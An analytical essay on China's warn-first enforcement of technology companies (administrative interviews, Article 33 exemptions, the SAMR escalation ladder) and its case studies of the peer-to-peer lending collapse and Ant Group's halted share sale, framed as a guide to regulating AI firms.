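# Lenient first-offense enforcement in China's technology sector and what it predicts for AI risk

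## How Chinese regulators warn before they punish

For most of the 2010s, the Chinese government let its internet companies grow under light supervision. Regulators often confronted online lenders, payment apps, ride-hailing services and shopping platforms, but they usually just met with the company, criticized it publicly and told it to fix the problem. Toward the end of 2020, this changed within weeks. Authorities halted the share sale of the payments company Ant Group that November, fined the shopping platform Alibaba the following April, and had the ride-hailing app Didi pulled from app stores in July 2021. In *Entering the Storm*, Ma and Guo (2022) trace the wave of antitrust cases to China's top leadership, which had set out to prevent the "disorderly expansion of capital". They count more than 100 concluded investigations, nearly one every three days.

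This history raises two questions. The first is what harm the tolerance allowed and what the crackdown that followed (a sudden, politically driven burst of severe enforcement) achieved. The second is whether the pattern predicts anything about artificial intelligence. China and several other jurisdictions now respond to many first violations by AI companies with warnings. If warnings let harmful practices run for years in lending and e-commerce, they might do the same for dangerous practices in AI. That depends largely on what a warning means under Chinese law and what happens when a company ignores one.

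A handful of agencies do most of the enforcement. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) handles competition and consumer protection. In April 2018 it took over antitrust powers that three agencies had shared, according to Clifford Chance's *Antitrust investigations in China* (2025). The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates internet content, data security and public AI services. DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, reported in 2022 that the CAC had proposed heavier penalties under the Cybersecurity Law. An amendment raising them took effect in January 2026. The central bank and separate banking and securities regulators supervise lenders, payment firms and share sales.

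### Reminders, interviews, orders and warnings

The mildest response is a reminder, a letter in which the regulator points out a risk and asks the company to deal with it, without imposing a penalty. Antitrust officials increasingly used confidential warnings and guidance letters in 2024, according to Fangda Partners' *2024 Antitrust China Annual Review* (2025). Because these are confidential, outsiders often cannot tell how many a company has received.

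The next step is the administrative interview (*yuetan*), in which a regulator summons a company to criticize its conduct and demand changes. Ng, writing in the University of Chicago's ProMarket, places it between guidance and investigation, with no direct legal effect but often followed by stronger action. Its basis in written law has become firmer over time. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisions on the Interview of Entities Providing Internet News Information Services* (2015) cover meetings at which officials warn the person in charge of a news service after a serious violation, point out the problems and order corrections. A 2022 revision of the Anti-Monopoly Law then authorized interviews in competition cases. Even so, an interview's force depends almost entirely on what the company expects to happen next.

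A rectification order is a formal instruction to correct a violation, usually by a deadline. Like an interview, it is not among the penalties listed in Article 9 of the National People's Congress' *Administrative Penalty Law of China* (2021), the general statute on fines and other sanctions. Article 28 also treats the order as separate from a penalty, since it requires an agency that imposes a penalty to order the violator to correct the conduct as well. Under many sector-specific laws, though, a company that ignores the order can be fined.

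A formal warning sounds no harsher than an interview, but it is a legal penalty. Article 9 lists it first, alongside a published notice of criticism and before fines and license revocations. Under Article 51 of the same law, an officer can issue a warning on the spot if the facts are beyond dispute. The company can defend itself, ask for administrative reconsideration or sue. These rights come with penalties, so a corner shop can appeal a written warning, but a technology company does not gain that right from an interview, even if the interview lowers its share price.

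### The two exemptions in Article 33

Article 33 of the Administrative Penalty Law requires an agency to waive the penalty if a violation is minor, the violator corrects it promptly and no harm results. It also allows the agency to waive the penalty for a first violation if the harm is slight and the violator corrects it promptly.

Only the discretionary rule is a first-offense exemption. The mandatory rule applies only to harmless violations, and as written, a company could use it repeatedly. Both rules require the violator to correct the violation, and neither covers violations that have done serious damage. When an agency waives a penalty, it must "educate" the violator instead.

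Under Article 36, regulators can no longer penalize a violation that they fail to discover within two years, or within five if it harmed people's life, health or financial security. For continuing violations, this period starts only when the conduct ends. A platform that runs an unlawful practice for six years can therefore still be penalized even if regulators didn't notice it during that time, which is one reason a long period of tolerance can end in a very large penalty.

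### Inclusive and prudent regulation

These exemptions belong to a wider policy that officials call inclusive and prudent regulation, under which regulators give new industries room to grow and penalize them sparingly. In its guidance on applying the policy to emerging industries, Fujian's market regulator (2022) paired tolerance for mistakes with a "safety bottom line" that companies may not cross. The policy has remained in place since the crackdown ended.

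The most detailed version now in force covers the Yangtze River Delta, the region around Shanghai where much of China's technology industry is based. In their joint rules on waiving and reducing penalties for minor violations, the market regulators of Jiangsu, Shanghai, Zhejiang and Anhui (2025) renewed a 2023 scheme from February 2026 to January 2031 and filled in terms that the national law leaves open. A violation counts as the "first" if the company has committed no other of the same kind in two years. Even a rectification order or a waiver within that period means that a new violation is not a first. Under the national law officials "may" waive the penalty, while under the regional rules they waive it "in principle".

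Two of the definitions matter for dangerous technology. A company that waits for an order and then obeys it still counts as having corrected the problem promptly, although officials are to give more credit for earlier action. And if a product created a safety risk but the company recalled it or otherwise contained the risk before anyone was harmed, officials may treat the violation as having had no harmful consequences, so a near miss can qualify for leniency. Officials must be cautious about waiving penalties for deliberate or grossly negligent violations that harm health or financial security, and they cannot show leniency where there is proof of grave harm.

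Officials use these powers often. Miao (2026), in *China's Yangtze River Delta Region Updates Leniency Rules to Boost Business Environment*, reported that Zhejiang province had waived or reduced penalties in more than 25,000 cases, involving over CNY1.7 billion (about $240 million). The figure for the whole region, 18,200 cases and more than CNY500 million, is lower because it covers only full exemptions. The fines waived in those regional cases average roughly CNY27,000 ($3,900) each. Most of these cases are small, so the totals are weak evidence of how regulators treat a company with hundreds of millions of users.

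The same approach extends to new technology. In April 2026 the government of Hangzhou, Alibaba's home city, told its officials to prefer reminders, persuasion and guidance talks with companies in emerging industries and to be cautious with penalties, according to GMT8 Press' *Hangzhou officials issue a document* (2026). In October five Zhejiang departments promised one-person AI companies "flexible" supervision and a list of minor violations that would go unpunished, according to Shi and Wang's (2026) report on the province's ten support measures. The same item in their notice provides for the registration of generative AI services, so the province is combining light penalties with a check before launch. The CAC has also put its discretion over penalties in writing, with five tiers from no penalty to aggravated penalty that took effect in August 2025, according to MLex's *China sets new administrative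 penalty benchmarks for Internet regulators* (2025).

In *'Not a crackdown'*, Chen (2026) reported in June that observers saw the increased scrutiny of technology giants and finance firms as the end of an era of administrative restraint. Chinese regulators in late 2026 are thus promising patience to small and new companies while increasing pressure on large ones.

### Why regulators go easy

Leniency is easier to justify than it may look from abroad, because China's minimum fines can be high even for minor violations. The Regulatory Review's *High Minimum Fines in China Undermine Administrative Discretion* opens with a small grocery store that a statutory minimum forced to pay about $9,600 for selling three dollars' worth of substandard celery. In 94 cases of unauthorized hog slaughtering after a 2021 rule change, officials imposed the CNY50,000 minimum in 34, some over goods worth less than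 $100. They went below the minimum or waived the fine in only 18. High minimums seem to make officials less willing to use their exemptions, because a heavy fine suggests that every violation is serious.

Frontline staff also face risks whether they punish a minor offense or let it go. *Seeking Answers to the Issue of Excessive Punishments for Minor Offenses* (Wang, 2025) describes a 74-year-old shopkeeper who was fined CNY50,000 over one expired bottle of wine priced at CNY78 and litigated for six years before prosecutors got the fine lifted. Environmental officers risk having their cases rejected as disproportionate if they apply the minimum penalties strictly, but they risk a charge of dereliction of duty if they hold back. A published list of violations that go unpunished protects them, which may explain why 26 provincial-level agencies now have one.

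Regulators also warn first because companies can struggle to know what the law requires. Xu and Hang (2026), in their report on Hangzhou's new compliance app, write that most small and medium-sized private firms in the city have no legal staff, and that a city with an advanced digital economy meets unsettled legal questions before others do. Hangzhou has responded with 68 compliance guides, including some on humanoid robots, brain–computer interfaces and open-source AI agents. Punishing a company for breaking a rule nobody had clearly stated is unfair, and it probably teaches other companies little except to stay out of the field. Another reason is that regulators are short of staff. An interview takes far fewer resources than an investigation, and Ng counts this among its main attractions.

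Only some of these reasons for warning first apply to a dominant platform. The law is still unclear and regulators are still overstretched, but the minimum fines are trivial for a company that size, and it has lawyers. The shortage of staff also weakens the warning, because a company that knows its regulator can carry out few investigations has less to fear from a meeting. Ng worries that such companies treat interviews as an easy way to gain time.

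### The "Three Letters and One Notice" ladder

In competition law, regulators have tried to fix this by writing down what comes after a warning. SAMR's *Notice on Establishing the Antitrust "Three Letters and One Notice" System*, dated November 29, 2023 and issued jointly with the office of the State Council's competition commission, sets out four steps.

| Step | Who acts | What triggers it | What the company must do |
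|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder and Urging Letter | SAMR or the commission's office | A risk of a cartel, an abuse of dominance or an unreported merger; a risk of broken promises to correct earlier conduct; poor cooperation with an inquiry | Report in writing, by a deadline, what it has done |
| Interview Notice | SAMR or the commission | A missed or inadequate correction after a reminder; a suspected cartel or abuse that has caused public controversy or other ill effects, or that calls for improvements; suspected obstruction | Submit written improvement measures by a deadline |
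| Investigation Notice | SAMR | Preliminary evidence of a cartel, an abuse, an unlawful merger or obstruction | Cooperate with the formal case |
| Administrative Penalty Decision | SAMR | An investigation that confirms a violation deserving a penalty | Comply within the time stated in the decision |

Government bodies that restrict competition go through the same steps, except that the last one is a recommendation from SAMR to their superiors instead of a fine. According to Ng, provincial authorities generally handle reminders and interviews, while SAMR investigates and punishes. The national notice names SAMR or the commission at every step, but it also directs the provinces to set up their own series of steps. In its local version of the notice, Shanghai's market regulator (2024) gave itself the power to send reminder letters.

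This comes close to graduated enforcement, in which each further violation brings a harsher response that the company can foresee, but the response is less foreseeable than the table suggests. If a company fails to make changes after an interview, or the problem comes back, SAMR is to open an investigation or take other measures, but the notice does not limit how long SAMR may wait. Ng finds that regulators keep considerable discretion over when to escalate and recommends more automatic triggers. SAMR can also skip steps, since preliminary evidence is enough to open an investigation without an earlier letter. And one of the triggers for an interview is public controversy, which requires someone outside the company to notice the problem. Hotel owners and merchants notice when a platform squeezes them, but a dangerous practice that has not yet hurt anyone may produce no complaints.

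### Leniency in law and leniency in practice

The leniency described above is all set out in writing, but much of the tolerance that China's technology companies enjoyed was unwritten. Regulators had the power to punish them and did not use it.

Merger filings are a clear example. The Anti-Monopoly Law, in force since August 2008, required companies to report large mergers in advance. *Failure To File Reportable Mergers* (Deng and Emch, 2021) notes that the first decision against a company for not reporting came in December 2014, more than six years later, because enforcing that duty was not a priority. No exemption covered those years, and companies could only infer from the lack of enforcement that they were safe. From December 2020, under the same statute, SAMR imposed the maximum fine in all 45 of its failure-to-file decisions involving internet companies, compared with one of six decisions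 against other companies.

Both written exemptions and practiced leniency can lead to soft-then-hard enforcement, in which regulators answer early violations with warnings and later ones with heavy penalties. A company can read a written exemption and know roughly where it stops, but practiced leniency has no stated limit and can end for reasons unrelated to the company's recent conduct. Most of the large technology cases involved practiced leniency. The first-offense exemption in the revised Administrative Penalty Law took effect on July 15, 2021, after regulators had halted Ant's share sale and fined Alibaba. Even if it had applied earlier, long-running conduct by a company that size would have been unlikely to meet its requirement that the harm be slight.

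## Peer-to-peer lending, from tolerance to abolition

Peer-to-peer (P2P) lending probably cost the public more than any other industry that Chinese regulators could have policed but mostly left alone. A P2P website matches savers with people or small firms who want to borrow. It checks the borrower, lists the loan and charges a fee. The saver is the lender, so she loses money if the borrower doesn't pay, and she can't withdraw early from a 12-month loan because the borrower has the money. Martin Chorzempa, a research fellow at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, pointed out in Caixin's *A Run on Peer-to-Peer Platforms Shouldn’t Be Possible* (2018) that customers should be unable to start a run on such a platform (all demanding their money at once), because the platform owes them nothing.

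*China Shadow Bankers Go Online as Peer-to-Peer Sites Boom* (Luo, 2012) describes how four friends in Shanghai started Ppdai, one of China's earliest peer-to-peer lending platforms, without knowing whether it was legal. They went ahead because they could find no rule against it. Banks were paying savers about 3% a year and, by one estimate Luo cites, lending to only 3% of small and medium-sized firms, so savers and borrowers were both eager for an alternative.

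As competitors arrived, platforms began to attract savers by promising to repay the principal even if the borrower defaulted. Huang (2022), in *Why did the Peer-to-peer Lending Market Fail in China?*, dates this shift to the years after 2012 and finds that almost every platform had become a shadow bank by 2016, taking on a bank's risks without a bank's supervision.

A platform that guaranteed loans needed a reserve to pay from, but platforms typically set aside 1% or 2% of each investment while more than 3% of loans were going bad. Many then bundled loans into savings products, which meant collecting customers' money before they had borrowers for it. These products often came due before the loans did. If borrowers paid late, the platform could pay its customers on time only with money from new customers. By then an honest platform with bad loans was operating much like a Ponzi scheme, and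 customers had no good way to tell them apart.

### What regulators knew

In September 2011 the China Banking Regulatory Commission (CBRC) warned that without intensive supervision P2P loans were likely to turn into illegal fundraising, according to Xinhua's *Banking watchdog warns of P2P loan risk* (2011). But the CBRC addressed the warning to banks, which it told to keep their staff out of the business. The following year a spokesman told Luo that P2P lending was outside the commission's official purview. Luo's article already described a site that had vanished five days after opening, with more than CNY1 million of its users' money.

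In 2013 the central bank surveyed platforms in Hunan, Shanghai and Chongqing and found most of the practices that later brought down the industry. ChinaFile's *Central Bank Raises the Red Flag over P2P Lending Risks* reported that platforms were packaging loans into investment products, taking disguised deposits and issuing guarantees they probably could not honor. Even a licensed guarantor could guarantee no more than ten times its capital, but five of the platforms had annual turnovers of CNY80 million to CNY500 million on registered capital of CNY3 million to CNY10 million. The central bank called a meeting that May to decide what to do. Most officials there thought specific rules would be premature because the industry, then worth nearly CNY60 billion, was so small compared with trusts and securities funds.

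Existing law covered the worst conduct. A CBRC official told reporters in 2014 that a platform committed an offense if it pooled lenders' money before finding borrowers, and that raising new money to pay old debts was illegal fundraising, according to Shanghai Daily's *CBRC warns about risks in P2P lending websites*. After the industry's end, Caixin's editorial *P2P Lending Might Have Disappeared* (2020) argued that it had been well known while the platforms were operating that most of them were acting as banks.

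*Too Much Technology and Too Little Regulation?* (Chen, Deakin and colleagues, 2021) gives a different account, based on interviews in 2017 and 2018 with people in and around the industry. A local official in Wenzhou said that even in 2015 the CBRC had little knowledge of what platforms were doing. Both accounts can be true. Regulators knew which practices were common and that they were illegal, but platforms didn't have to register with any financial regulator, so officials couldn't easily see which platforms were using those practices or how much money was involved. This matters for whether lenient enforcement can catch danger early, because officials had identified the danger by 2013 at the latest and still did not use that knowledge to find and stop individual offenders.

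### Why they waited

No regulator wanted responsibility for P2P lending, which a senior central government official described to Chorzempa in 2015 as a game of hot potato. The CBRC had two or three full-time staff working on how to regulate thousands of platforms, and it would leave supervision to the local government where each platform was registered. Wang Guangxian, Shanghai's deputy chief procurator, said in Caixin's *P2P Crisis Highlights Need for Regulatory Rethink, Advisers Say* (2019) that everyone could see problems might emerge from a new platform, "but no one wants to take the first step to regulate".

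Local governments also had a reason to tolerate the platforms. Platforms could direct loans to government projects, and closing a platform would cut off that money. Chorzempa visited a government-backed platform whose staff openly told him that they financed projects that banks wouldn't. The supposedly independent company guaranteeing those loans worked in the same government-owned offices.

Chen, Deakin and colleagues identify two national policy aims among the motives for the hands-off approach. The central government wanted more credit for small firms, and it was promoting internet businesses under its 2015 "Internet Plus" plan. MERICS's *Chaotic markets meet uninformed investors in China’s online finance sector* notes that the State Council (China's cabinet) and the banking regulator both issued statements supporting online finance. Many savers took this support to mean that the government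 would rescue them if a platform failed, which made them less careful about where they put their money.

Some companies went from no penalty to criminal prosecution, an even more abrupt change than the sequence of warnings and penalties in the previous section. Wang said that Shanghai prosecutors had handled hundreds of cases of fundraising fraud or illegal deposit-taking that came straight from the police, in which no agency had imposed an administrative penalty.

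### Ezubao and the 2016 rules

Ezubao opened in July 2014 and grew into one of China's largest platforms. It advertised on state television before the evening news and held its annual meeting in the Great Hall of the People, the seat of the national legislature. Its chairman later admitted at trial that the company had invented projects to raise money. Police began a criminal investigation in December 2015, and victims protested in 34 cities.

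Ezubao took more than CNY50 billion ($7.3 billion) from about 900,000 people in less than two years. Accounts of the losses differ, partly because it had repaid some of the money. It still owed CNY38 billion when police made arrests in early 2016, according to The China Project's *Two Chinese executives sentenced to life prison for ponzi scheme* (2017). Yicai Global's *Court Fines Financing Platform Ezubao's Operator and Its Parent Over USD290 Million* reported that police recovered some cash, property and gold for investors. In 2019, however, a vice president of the Supreme People's Court used the case as an example of money that courts could not get back.

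The government began a "special rectification" campaign in April 2016, and in August the CBRC and three other departments issued the first detailed rules, which confined platforms to matching borrowers with lenders. Platforms could no longer take deposits or guarantee loans, and they had to keep customers' money at a custodian bank. An individual could borrow at most CNY200,000 on one platform and CNY1 million across all platforms; for companies, the limits were CNY1 million and CNY5 million. Every platform, old or new, had to register with its local financial regulator.

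Platforms had 12 months to comply, according to Fintech News. This was in effect a cure period (a set time in which a company can correct a violation and avoid a penalty) for the whole industry. Many platforms kept offering guarantees, and Chorzempa took the failures of 2018 as evidence that many had ignored the rules. Caixin's *The Fall of Peer-to-Peer Lending in China* describes others that switched to small unsecured "cash loans". Annual interest on these loans exceeded 1,000% in extreme cases, and regulators capped their total cost at 36% in 2017.

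Platforms that wanted to comply had trouble doing so. A lawyer told Chen, Deakin and colleagues that registration in Shenzhen apparently required approval from seven government departments. The city also required platforms to use a custodian bank with a local subsidiary. This ruled out the small banks that had charged CNY100,000 to CNY200,000 a year. The large banks had little interest in the business and charged about ten times as much. The requirements kept changing, and in practice platforms could not register, so a cure period did them little good.

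### The run of 2018 and the closure

In December 2017 the office running the campaign told all platforms to complete registration by the end of June 2018. Two weeks before the deadline, Guo Shuqing, the head of the banking regulator, warned the public that anyone promised a return of 10% or more should be prepared to lose their money. Savers began to withdraw their money. MERICS, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that problems surfaced at 150 platforms in June, compared with 217 in all of 2017. Outstanding loans fell from over CNY1.3 trillion in June to under CNY1 trillion in July. Police rounded up people who had planned to demonstrate outside the regulator's headquarters on August 6.

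The authorities extended the rectification campaign by two years that July and issued a checklist of 108 compliance questions in August. From December 19 they instead began steering platforms either to become small-loan companies or to close. A plan to register the surviving platforms, with minimum capital of CNY500 million for a national platform, leaked in April 2019, but regulators never officially published it. Some provinces banned the business, and officials in Hunan said that none of the province's platforms had passed inspection.

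On November 6, 2020, three days after regulators halted Ant Group's share sale, an official announced that three platforms were left, according to Caixin's *China’s 4-Year Crackdown Leaves Just Three P2P Lenders Standing* (2020). No platforms were left by the end of the month.

Sources disagree about how many platforms there were at the peak. Counts of platforms operating at one time range from about 3,300 to 3,800, all for late 2015 or January 2016. The highest is from *Monitoring Fintech Firms* (Chen, Hu and Zhang, 2023), which also counts 6,887 platforms ever founded. Officials used larger figures. The Caixin report cites about 5,000, *Only 15 P2P Lenders Are Left in China After Two-Year Crackdown* (Zhang, 2020) cites 5,000 "in 2017", and Bloomberg's *China's Peer-to-Peer Lending Purge Leaves $115 Billion in Losses* (2020) gives Guo's figure as about 6,000.

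The official numbers most likely include platforms that had already failed. In June 2016 the CBRC counted 1,778 problem platforms, 43.1% of all online lenders, according to Fintech News. That implies a total of about 4,100 platforms, of which about 2,300 were free of problems. The latter figure is close to the 2,448 platforms that CGAP, a research group on financial inclusion, gives for 2016. Counts of operating platforms are better for comparing one year with another.

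The table uses these where possible. Most come from Wangdaizhijia, a portal that tracked the industry, as reported in several Caixin articles, including *China's Incredible Shrinking P2P Lending Industry*. The lending volumes are from Chen, Hu and Zhang for 2016 and from Chen, Deakin and colleagues for later years. The balance for 2015 is from *Bring the shadow to the light* (Li, Li and Chang, 2023), and later balances are from Bloomberg and Chorzempa.

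| Year | Platforms operating | New loans in the year (CNY billion) | Loans outstanding (CNY billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | over 3,600 (November) | – | 240 (midyear) |
| 2016 | 2,448 | 2,063 | – |
| 2017 | 2,282 (January 2018) | 2,805 | 1,220 (December) |
| 2018 | 1,065 (January 2019) | just under 1,800 | over 1,300 (June); under 1,000 (July) |
| 2019 | 646 (September) | 965 | – |
| 2020 | 29, then 15 (August); 3, then 0 (November) | – | over 800 unpaid at failed platforms (August) |

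Guo put the unpaid debt at more than CNY800 billion ($115 billion) in August 2020. That figure includes loans that some borrowers might still have repaid, so it overstates the final loss by an amount nobody has published. By February 2021, police had recovered just over CNY80 billion in assets. For *China’s P2P purge leaves millions of victims out in the cold*, Tang interviewed a woman whose mother had put the family's entire savings, over CNY1 million, into one platform. Local agencies in Beijing had rejected all her petitions.

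### Huang's account of the failure

Huang, an economist at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, used industry data and news reports to sort 6,292 platform collapses by cause. Owners closed 40% of the platforms voluntarily, and another 19% ran short of cash. In 1,219 cases (19%) the owner absconded, and in 397 (6%) regulators were investigating possible fraud. Absconding and suspected fraud thus account for about a quarter of the recorded collapses, though some owners who closed voluntarily may also have been hiding wrongdoing.

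Among the largest failures, fraud was far more common. Huang lists 30 platforms that each left more than CNY1 billion unpaid, and 27 of them involved a conviction for financial fraud. But a conviction doesn't prove that a platform was insolvent from the start. Prosecutors could also charge platforms with illegal deposit-taking, and any platform that pooled and guaranteed money was doing something close to that.

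To explain why almost every platform took that path, Gu, Gui and Huang (2021) built a model in a working paper of the same title. Suppose *n* platforms share the savers equally, and the regulator has the staff to watch only *l* of them. A platform that merely matches borrowers and lenders earns a fee *f* on each yuan. A platform that guarantees repayment can expect to earn, on each yuan:

(1 − *l*/*n*) + (*l*/*n*) × (*f* + *pr* − *r*)

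Here *r* is what the platform has promised the saver and *p* is the share of borrowers who succeed and repay. The first part covers the case where nobody is watching and the owner runs off with the whole yuan. In the second part, the regulator is watching, so the owner must pay out *r* while collecting only *pr* from borrowers. Because some borrowers always fail, the second part is worth less than the plain fee. If the regulator could watch everyone, guarantees would never be worth offering. As more platforms open and the number of inspectors stays the same, the chance of escaping notice rises, and past a certain number of platforms they all switch to guarantees. The switch happens sooner if savers believe that guarantees always hold.

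In the model, every unwatched guarantor steals the money. This is an exaggeration, since about one in five collapses in the data involved an owner who absconded, but the mechanism fits the history well. It also implies that letting every platform enter the market further weakens an understaffed regulator's warnings, because each new entrant lowers the chance that the regulator will deal with any particular platform.

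A few platforms dominated in the United States and Britain, and they did not guarantee principal. Huang attributes this to weaker competition, more professional investors and stricter regulation. The Chinese market was also much larger, with $328 billion of lending in 2017 compared with $17 billion in the US and $6 billion in Britain. Regulators in both countries had stepped in while the business was small. The US Securities and Exchange Commission ordered Prosper, the first American platform, to stop selling unregistered investments in November 2008, and Prosper made no new loans for months. British platforms had to pass a basic fitness test to get a license even before 2014, when a new regulator began checking their resources and business model before authorizing them. Both countries also had better credit records and more professional investors, so we can't tell from this comparison how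 much of the difference was due to regulation. It does suggest that the industry can survive when regulators check companies before letting them operate.

### Did the crackdown cause the failures or expose them?

Much of the timing suggests that leniency let fraud grow until it collapsed, though another reading is that many platforms were sound and the government's abrupt reversal destroyed them by setting off a run. The CBRC had counted 1,778 problem platforms two months before it issued the 2016 rules. Lending kept rising for well over a year afterward, which would be odd if the rules had crippled sound businesses. More than 60% of platforms had stopped operating by February 2018, before the run, and Li and colleagues cite research that attributes 40% of those collapses to fraud and 18% to poor performance. In Huang's list of the biggest failures, the four platforms that failed before 2018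 account for about half of the unpaid money.

Chen, Hu and Zhang tested the effect of supervision more directly. They reasoned that officials visit nearby companies more often, so they compared platforms by driving distance to the local regulator's office, using 18,044 annual observations from 2007 to 2019. A platform 1% farther away was roughly 1% more likely to collapse. More distant platforms were also more likely to end in fraud and less likely to close in an orderly way.

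Because a swindler might choose a remote office on purpose, the researchers looked at changes the platforms had not chosen. When Hangzhou's regulator moved in October 2016, platforms that ended up farther away began to collapse more often. When a subway station opened near a platform, making inspections easier, collapses became less likely. The effect of distance also weakened after August 2016, when the new rules made local authorities clearly responsible. These results all suggest that closer supervision reduced fraud and that China could have had less fraud by supervising sooner, though one city's office move is a narrow basis for a national conclusion.

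The evidence for the second reading comes from mid-2018. Li and colleagues tracked platforms weekly through the registration deadline, using 21,684 observations. The number of investors fell by 73% at smaller platforms and by 47% at the 30 largest. Signs of quality that had reassured investors, such as a custodian bank, a third-party guarantee or venture capital backing, no longer made any difference. Investors seem to have trusted only size, apparently because they expected the government to rescue a large platform. Size was also a poor guide. Tuandai, the 15th-largest platform at the end of 2018, collapsed the next year, and its managers pleaded guilty to raising money through fake projects.

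If savers were fleeing good and bad platforms alike, the run must have hurt some platforms that would otherwise have survived. It probably also turned good loans into bad ones. Chorzempa explains that borrowers had kept default rates artificially low by borrowing from one platform to repay another, which they could no longer do once new loans dried up. Chen, Deakin and colleagues add that some borrowers may have stopped paying in the hope that their platform would fail before it could sue them.

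The date a platform failed is a poor guide to when it got into trouble. *The failure of Chinese peer-to-peer lending platforms* (He and Li, 2020) found that the owners of failing platforms were much less likely to abscond just before major political events, and that failures became more likely afterward. Some platforms that seemed to fail because of a policy change had therefore been failing for a while. Fraud also did damage independently of regulation. Li's *Essays on the Economics of Peer to Peer Lending* found that after Ezubao collapsed, other platforms faced a higher risk of default and had to pay savers more.

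None of these studies isolates the effect of the 2016 rules on sound platforms, which would be hard to do because the rules applied everywhere at once and left no comparison group. Still, the first reading explains more of the damage. The run was real, but it was possible only because platforms had spent years making promises that a matching service should not make, while regulators who knew about those promises did little to stop them. By 2018 officials had to either leave insolvent platforms open or close them and frighten the customers of every platform. The same choice in 2013 would have put far less money at risk, because the entire industry was then worth less than a tenth of what its investors were still owed in 2020.

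## Ant Group and the halted share sale

As of June 2020, Ant Group, the Alibaba affiliate that runs the payment app Alipay, had arranged about CNY2.1 trillion of outstanding loans, more than the entire peer-to-peer industry at its peak. Its borrowers were mostly repaying on time, but regulators still halted its share sale that November. In this case, they did not wait for a financial collapse before taking strict action.

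### How Ant earned fees on loans that banks funded

Alibaba created Alipay in 2004 because buyers and sellers on its shopping site Taobao didn't trust each other. Alipay held the buyer's money and released it once the goods arrived. It handled CNY118 trillion of payments in the year to June 2020, according to TechNode's *Ant Group IPO filings* (2020). From 2013 users could also move spare cash into Yu'e Bao, a money-market fund (a pool of short-term, low-risk debt) that paid more than a bank account.

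Lending came later and soon earned the most. Huabei works like a virtual credit card and Jiebei offers small short-term loans. About 500 million people borrowed through them in the year to June 2020, many of them young people with no credit card or only a low-limit one, according to The Standard's *Focus on lending*. Credit brought in 39.4% of Ant's revenue in the first half of 2020.

Ant used its data on customers' purchases and payments to decide who could borrow, but it put up very little of the money. About 100 partner institutions and investors who had bought the loans as securities held 98% of the CNY1.73 trillion in consumer credit outstanding that June, leaving roughly CNY35 billion on Ant's own books. The Asset reported that the partner bank paid Ant a technology service fee of 2.08% on a typical loan.

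Suppose Ant and a bank make a CNY1,000 loan together. Ant contributes CNY20 and the bank CNY980, and the bank pays Ant a fee of about CNY20 at the start. If the borrower never repays anything, Ant breaks even and the bank loses about CNY1,000. The company choosing the borrowers loses almost nothing by choosing badly, which economists call moral hazard. The problem in peer-to-peer lending was nearly the reverse, because platforms guaranteed the loans.

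Ant did have a reason to be careful, since banks would have stopped funding its loans if too many went bad. It first disclosed its overdue rates in its 2020 prospectus. Loans more than 30 days late made up 1.56% of the total in 2019, up from 1.43% in 2018, while the figure for commercial banks was almost 3%, according to Caixin's *Ant's IPO Filings Reveal Scope and Momentum of Payment Giant's Business* (2020). These numbers are reassuring but not conclusive, because when lending grows fast, many loans are too new to have gone bad, which keeps the overdue rate low.

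### The tolerant years

Ant's founder, Jack Ma, started Alipay when it was unclear whether a private company could legally handle other people's payments. "If someone has to go to jail, I'll go," he reportedly said. The central bank recognized such services only in 2010 and licensed Alipay the following year (Zhang 2021, *Agility Over Stability*). It was also slow to limit Yu'e Bao, which soon became China's largest online money-market fund. It didn't begin to do so until 2017, partly because officials had welcomed the fund as a way to loosen state control of the financial markets.

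With consumer credit, the main problem was divided jurisdiction. The national banking regulator supervised MYbank, an online bank in which Ant owned a stake, but Huabei and Jiebei belonged to small-loan companies, which answered to local regulators. In August 2020, before the dispute became public, *Ant Group's Lightning Growth Shows Chinese Regulators Must Get With the Times* (Ling, 2020) warned that these local agencies were too weak to supervise a company of Ant's size. It also pointed out that some data on Huabei and Jiebei loans had not reached the central bank's credit reporting system, which exists partly to stop people from running up debts with several lenders at once. Local governments had little reason to act on either problem, because a successful platform brought them growth and jobs.

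The central bank, which would have to rescue any bank that failed, pressed for tighter rules. By 2018 it was drafting capital and risk-management requirements for companies that owned several kinds of financial business, but the final version came out only in September 2020, a few weeks before Ant's planned listing. Euromoney's *Are new People's Bank of China rules an anti-Ant thing?* called the rules long overdue. Meanwhile, the State Council endorsed inclusive and prudent regulation of internet platforms in three consecutive annual reports, the third in May 2020.

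Ant took advantage of the delay. According to Zhang, it introduced lending, insurance and investment products that seemed to fall outside existing rules, and played one regulator off against another. It also insisted that it was a technology company, although almost 90% of its revenue came from financial services, and in 2020 it dropped "Financial" from its name. Being seen as a technology company could bring lighter regulation and a higher share price, since investors paid about four times as much for a yuan of a technology firm's earnings as for a yuan of a bank's.

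Ant's shareholders may have protected it too. A Wall Street Journal investigation, republished by Kanebridge News, found that they included the national pension fund, China's sovereign wealth fund and its largest insurers. Another was Boyu Capital, a private-equity firm co-founded by a grandson of the former leader Jiang Zemin. Boyu was based in Hong Kong and Chinese rules restricted foreign ownership of payment companies, so it invested through a chain of mainland firms. The last firm in the chain held nearly 1% of Ant. The prospectus didn't mention Boyu's role. Ant said it had fully disclosed its ownership.

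Zhang argues that regulators hesitate to act against a company when doing so would cost powerful people money. Neither Zhang nor the Journal identifies a rule that Ant's shareholders blocked, so it is plausible but unproven that they contributed to the delay. There is better evidence that the shareholders helped with the listing. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that having state investors helped the application get through the securities regulators, who approved it in a month. The securities regulator also wanted Ant as a showpiece for Shanghai's new technology exchange, the STAR Market. It was therefore speeding up the share sale while another agency was writing rules that would reduce Ant's value.

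### Ten days in 2020

On October 24, 2020, at a Shanghai financial conference attended by some of the country's top financial officials, Ma accused China's state banks of thinking like pawnshops. He called the Basel Accords, the international standards for bank capital, a club for the elderly, and complained that officials were regulating the future with yesterday's methods. The same day in Beijing, Pan Gongsheng, a deputy governor of the central bank, criticized non-financial companies that had "blindly expanded" into finance under complicated ownership structures. People close to the bank told the Journal that he meant Ant.

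A newspaper affiliated with the central bank then published three days of commentaries rebutting Ma's speech. On October 31 a committee under Vice Premier Liu He, which coordinates the financial regulators, decided that fintech firms must follow the same rules as traditional lenders, according to BloombergQuint's *Why China Changed the Rules on Jack Ma's Ant Group*.

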